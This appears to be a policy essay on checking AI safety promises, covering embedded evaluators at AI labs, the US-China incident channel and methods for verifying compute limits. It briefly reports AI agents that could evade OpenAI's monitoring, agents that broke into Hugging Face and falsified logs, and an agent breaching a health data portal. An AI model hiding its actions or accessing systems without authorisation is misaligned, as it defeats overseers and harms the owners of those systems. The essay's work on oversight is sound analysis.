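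In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, with the details of access and reporting still to be settled. Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic, which raises a different problem. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm as large as Accenture hardly depends on one partner, so the arrangement may well meet the criteria as written. But a firm that earns money from its clients' use of Claude has a reason not to publish anything that would discourage that use. Mowshowitz's doubt about Goodfire applies here too, and the remedy for both is to publish what the evaluator earns from the relationship.

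Even METR's team is small for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

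### The accord's other signatories

The other four companies that signed the accord were Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. None of them seems to have announced embedded evaluators by the end of November. xAI has given METR access and tokens for its assessments, but this is ordinary outside testing, which companies already allowed before anyone promised employee-like access.

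This is weak evidence of bad faith. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's description of the accord mentions embedding, and the companies had signed it only two months earlier. Altman's pledge made OpenAI easier to criticise than companies that had promised less and, as far as the public can tell, done less. If critics focus only on companies that make ambitious promises, executives may learn to make vaguer ones.

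### A clean finding or a narrow search

Evaluators who report finding nothing may have searched everywhere, or they may have been kept away from the problem. The American scientists who toured Dimona wrote clean reports because their hosts had controlled what they saw. Readers can tell these cases apart only if evaluators are free to say what they asked for and did not get.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An evaluator asks for the training logs. It would find an existing fault 90% of the time with the logs and 30% of the time without them. A company refuses the request 60% of the time if there is a fault and 30% of the time if there isn't, since it may be protecting trade secrets. The evaluator then reports that it found nothing.

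| What the reader is told | Chance of a fault |
| --- | --- |
| The evaluator had the logs and found nothing | 1% |
| The company refused the logs, and the evaluator found nothing | 26% |
| The evaluator found nothing (the logs are not mentioned) | 10% |

The second figure is (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.084 / 0.324 = 0.26. A clean report after a refusal should leave this reader more worried than before, because the refusal is mild evidence of a fault and a clean result from a weakened search does little to offset it. A reader who hears nothing about the logs ends up at 10% in both cases, which is too high if the evaluator had the logs and much too low if it didn't.

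The newer agreements let evaluators disclose more about what OpenAI withholds. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will go further by publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its findings. It will also give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see the evidence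 missing from the public version.

METR has followed a similar practice at Anthropic for some time. In its review of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR listed the kinds of non-public evidence it had used, including internal documents and interviews with key employees. In its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warned readers that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of the report.

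Even with the right to disclose refusals, evaluators can report only refusals of things they knew to ask for. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". A team that can't talk freely to staff may never learn that a relevant set of logs exists, and its list of refused requests will then look reassuringly short. Transluce's promise to publish its requests therefore partly makes up for narrow access, but it can't replace conversations with staff.

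Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Its public report will therefore cover only released models, and a clean result should not reassure anyone about the internal ones. The board committee will know more, but outsiders will have to trust it to act.

### Findings published by December 2026

None of OpenAI's November pilots had produced a public report by the end of the month, and Transluce had not yet started work. The available findings came from earlier exercises or from Anthropic.

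On 22 October METR and Redwood published their summary of the summer pilot. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, some of which could have let an agent's actions escape notice. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses in practice. If so, the pilot did what a check should do, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for them.

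METR had published criticism of Anthropic well before it got desks at the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research at an earlier stage than Anthropic had considered.

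METR returned to the subject on 5 November with an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to accelerate its own research. MPR News' version of the NPR story (2026) links to the assessment. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR doubted the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk is low.

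METR's assessment appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, so it is hard to say how much that access contributed to it. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year with less access. A better measure will be whether the embedded team finds problems that those earlier reviews missed, and whether Anthropic lets it describe them.

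## Checking AI agreements between governments

Two governments that want to check each other's promises about AI must first agree on what they promised, whereas an evaluator inside an AI company has to agree on terms with only one firm. The United States and China had not publicly agreed on what they were promising when their presidents met in November 2026.

### The arrangement of September 2026

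Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two countries' lead trade negotiators, held a first session around their trade talks of 20 to 23 September. Xi made a state visit to Washington that week, and afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

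The White House published the American account as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account as a list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with AI between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas. The American wording below comes from Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

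| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

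The last row shows a minor case of one side taking a polite reply for agreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and used "AI" in its own text. The difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for everything others call AI. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary program could argue that the program was not "super intelligence".

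The two governments also seem to expect different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

### What would count as an incident

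Neither government published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the kind of notice each side would give the other was also unclear. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line.

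Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers about which AI incidents would trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks that use AI. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same in China and harmed nobody, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's definition but perhaps not under Chan's.

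Governments also have to learn of incidents, and Triolo pointed out that each country would first need a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious ones. A company may not know about an incident either, since attackers can conceal it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A 24-hour deadline could start when the intrusion happens, when the company discovers it, or when an official decides it is serious, and these could be weeks apart.

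A fast warning is also likely to be uncertain. An analyst quoted in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*) said that it is often hard to judge quickly whether a state, an individual or an accident is behind an AI incident. A government under attack would want to know this. A message that "our agents did this by mistake" is weak evidence, because a deliberate attacker would send it too. In the Nottingham experiment, most players who defected and claimed to have meant well were lying. The receiving government would need something it could check, such as the company's logs, and neither side has publicly promised to provide that.

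### What the presidents settled in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

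Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But the next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He also said they had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

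These are different promises. If a ship's defences pick out incoming missiles and fire at them faster than a sailor could react, that would break a rule about "any" military decision, but not one about launching major operations. "Involved" is also unclear, since it could mean giving the order, approving a list of targets or watching a screen. In September Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The plan is easier to reconcile with a rule about major operations than with one about every decision.

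The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That could include weapons, but he did not mention them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the military understanding in a written statement after the talks. After Eisenhower and Macmillan talked alone at Gettysburg, their officials at least compared drafts the next morning.

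A Chinese official trying to work out American policy that month would have found mixed signals. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd, and said he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation. But he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous in the same interview in which he announced the agreement. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms can rent in other countries.

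The two governments set the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. So the presidents left Shenzhen with an unwritten principle about human control and sent the practical questions about the channel back to their officials.

### Allies that test models together

The United States and China are rivals, and are partners only in that neither wants an accident to start a war. Britain and the United States have cooperated much more closely. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes would share methods and carry out at least one joint exercise. Both institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. They published a joint report on it in November and another on OpenAI's o1 in December.

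The British and American institutes were checking a company, and neither had to verify what the other government was doing. That made cooperation easier, as did the alliance between their countries. Joint testing is also a good way to expose differences in interpretation. If one institute calls a model dangerous and the other calls it safe, they can compare the tests they ran on it and find out why. However, both institutes depend on the company's consent.

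Rivals would find this very hard to copy, because no American company is likely to hand an unreleased model to a Chinese laboratory. Bessent's exchange of "best practices" would let each side see how the other tests models, but not necessarily the models or the results. Even that requires the right people. At the two countries' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Trade negotiators now lead both sides. They are senior enough to get decisions made but may be tempted to trade AI safety for purchases of farm goods.

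### Six ways to check an AI agreement

If governments agreed on a definite rule, they would need to check compliance without trusting each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. It is a RAND working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, that had not yet gone through formal peer review. It covers only large projects, which use thousands of specialised AI chips for months. Inspectors would check that what a country declares is true, as in nuclear material accounting, and look for anything it has not declared.

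The chips themselves could keep the records. Some already have security features that control which software they start up with or protect data while processing it. An improved version could log traces of everything the chip did, for confidential analysis. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of the six approaches, and eventually the smallest margin of error. But a country would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed, and a maker could hide a way around the log. Owners might have to replace older chips. Engineers still have to develop thoroughly vetted designs and get them into leading products.

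Inspectors could instead attach *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the traffic reveals a good deal about the work. Both countries would examine the taps before installing them. Technicians could fit some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest need redesigned hardware. Researchers have not yet found a way to prove from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job, so an operator might disguise a second job as part of the declared one.

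The third method uses cruder measurements, such as electricity consumption. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a small set of chips that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. They would then compare the total declared work with the amount of computing estimated from the data centre's power use. An operator could cheat by exaggerating how much power the declared work needs, or by writing code designed to pass the partial rerun. Baker and colleagues include detecting both kinds of cheating among the open research problems.

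The other three methods rely on people, and governments could start them much sooner. A whistleblower programme would protect and reward employees who confidentially report a violation. How well it works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If 200 people know of a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. A government that expects whistleblowers will therefore keep its project small and choose staff who are unlikely to talk.

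Interviews could draw information from employees who would never volunteer it. An inspector who asks ten engineers separately what a cluster was used for in March may notice that their answers conflict. This fails if the engineers are good liars or have rehearsed, as the staff at Dimona had. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

Finally, each country can spy on the other. Intelligence agencies don't need permission to look, and they may find a data centre that the host never showed to inspectors. But third parties find it harder to verify what an agency reports. Policymakers may also overlook a correct finding, as seems to have happened with the American intelligence report of December 1960 on Dimona.

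Baker and colleagues expect that methods based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around technical methods until research advances considerably. Giving inspectors physical access could fill part of the gap in the meantime, since they need no new technology to walk through a building and count chips.

Using several verification methods is better than using one, provided they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss a violation half the time, independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But a security service that frightens employees out of reporting violations can also coach them for interviews, so employee reports and interviews may well fail together. Intimidation doesn't change a power meter's readings, which is a good reason to pursue technical methods even though they will take longer to be ready.

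Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could make a host's refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Under such a rule, Israel's restrictions on the last visit to Dimona would have been a breach, whatever the buildings contained.

### A promise to be responsible and a limit on computing

Whether verification works depends on how specific the promise is. A pledge between governments to "develop advanced AI responsibly" is harder to check than an agreement that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model.

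| | "Develop advanced AI responsibly" | No training run above 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a country declares | Its policies, and that it follows them | Its AI chips, their location and every large training run |
| What inspectors measure | They might read test reports or count safety staff | How many chips ran, for how long and how hard |
| What they compare it with | Their own idea of responsibility | The limit |
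| What counts as a breach | Nothing definite | A total above 10²⁶ |

Inspectors of the first pledge could collect a great deal of information and still have no finding. For the second, they need one calculation:

Operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time

Say a country declares a run on 20,000 chips that lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40% of that on average. The total is

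20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 6.9 × 10²⁵,

which is about 30% below the limit. Inspectors can count the chips, and the electricity records should show how long they ran. The 40% is harder to confirm because it depends on how well the engineers wrote their software. If the true figure was 60%, the total was 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the country broke the agreement. Baker and colleagues therefore want better ways to estimate how efficiently a given job could run and how much power it should draw.

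The numerical limit also has some vague words in it. Companies often train a model further after the main run, and negotiators would have to decide whether this counts towards the total. They would also have to decide how to count two models that a developer trains just under the limit and then combines. Two governments can settle these questions in an annex, but they could not use one to list everything that is irresponsible.

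### How undeclared chips affect the result

The calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about. About 7,900 hidden chips running at 40% of top speed could reach 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, which would be an excellent result in most audits, they still can't rule out a forbidden run on the 10,000 missing chips.

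Suppose the inspectors can say only that the number of undeclared chips is somewhere between zero and 20,000, and they consider every number in this range equally likely. The chance that the country has enough for a secret run within a year is then

(20,000 − 7,900) / 20,000 = 60%.

A government with enough hidden chips to break the rule may not be breaking it, since the chips may be in a warehouse or running a weather forecast. If inspectors see a 60% chance that a government has enough hidden chips, and a one in five chance that it would cheat if it did, the chance of a violation is 12%. These numbers are invented, and the one in five is a judgment about intentions, which the numerical limit had seemed to make unnecessary.

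| Undeclared chips could number | Chance of having enough for a secret run in a year | Chance of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 20,000 | 60% | 12% |
| 0 to 10,000 | 21% | 4% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0% | 0% |

If inspectors count accurately enough to halve the range, the risk falls by about two thirds. Halving the range again removes the risk, at least for a year. A government willing to wait could still reach the same goal with 4,000 chips in two years, so inspectors would have to keep counting.

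Sales records could narrow estimates of how many AI chips a country has, but they miss smuggled chips. A country can also rent chips in a third country, where inspectors under a two-country agreement would have no right to go. Such an agreement might therefore need the cooperation of every country with large data centres.

### Secrets, better algorithms and aims that nobody can measure

Inspectors who check what a company is training may also learn how it does the training. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would exempt smaller projects and analyse records confidentially, so that inspectors learned little beyond whether a declaration was true. They are also wary of tools that can enforce a rule as well as check it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These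 precautions are sensible, but confidential analysis relies on technology that is not ready. For some years, governments may have to choose between keeping their secrets and getting a convincing answer, as Brazil did when it covered its centrifuges.

Progress in algorithms is a harder problem for a fixed limit. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every year, after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations can produce a model that would have needed eight times as many when the governments signed. A secret project to match the best model allowed at the start would need fewer than 1,000 hidden chips instead of 7,900. Negotiators could schedule reductions in the limit, but they would have to guess the rate of progress. A lower limit would also bring more harmless projects under inspection, and the smallest of them might escape methods meant for thousands of chips.

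Computing power is also only a rough measure of danger. A modest model trained on the right biological data might help a terrorist more than a huge one that writes software. Baker and colleagues concede that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. Governments could instead agree on tests, such as how much a model helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors could confirm that the declared model took the test and got the declared score. But the score is useful only if the test measures the danger well, and testing was also the weak point of the companies' if-then commitments. A power meter can't verify the understanding in Shenzhen either, because it can't show whether an officer thought about a target or just pressed a button.

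### Restraint without complete verification

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest argue that costly signals can reassure a rival even when verification is incomplete. If so, governments need not wait for perfect instruments. An invented example shows how the two can work together. A government gains 10 by secretly breaking a limit and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. With *q* as the chance of being caught, its expected gain from cheating is

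10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*,

so it complies only if *q* is above 1/3. Now suppose that it first stakes something valuable on its good conduct, such as access to foreign chips, and would lose 40 if caught. It then complies if *q* is above 1/5. Inspectors who would catch one violation in four are not good enough in the first case but are in the second. A government that meant to cheat would also have reason to refuse the larger stake, so accepting it tells the rival something.

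This seems right, but it does not help with a promise to be "responsible", because the government loses its stake only if both sides can recognise a breach. Patell and Guest's own type shift problem also applies, since the next president may value the stake less. A rival that already expects the worst may also dismiss the signal, much as the Americans who doubted Iran most were the least moved by its concessions.

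So far Washington and Beijing have sent each other few signals about AI that required a sacrifice. Talks require little, and the chip restrictions of 16 November were costly to China. The incident channel could change this modestly. A government that used it to report an embarrassing accident before the other side noticed would be admitting a failure it might have hidden. The other government could check the report against its own damaged systems without inspecting any foreign data centres.
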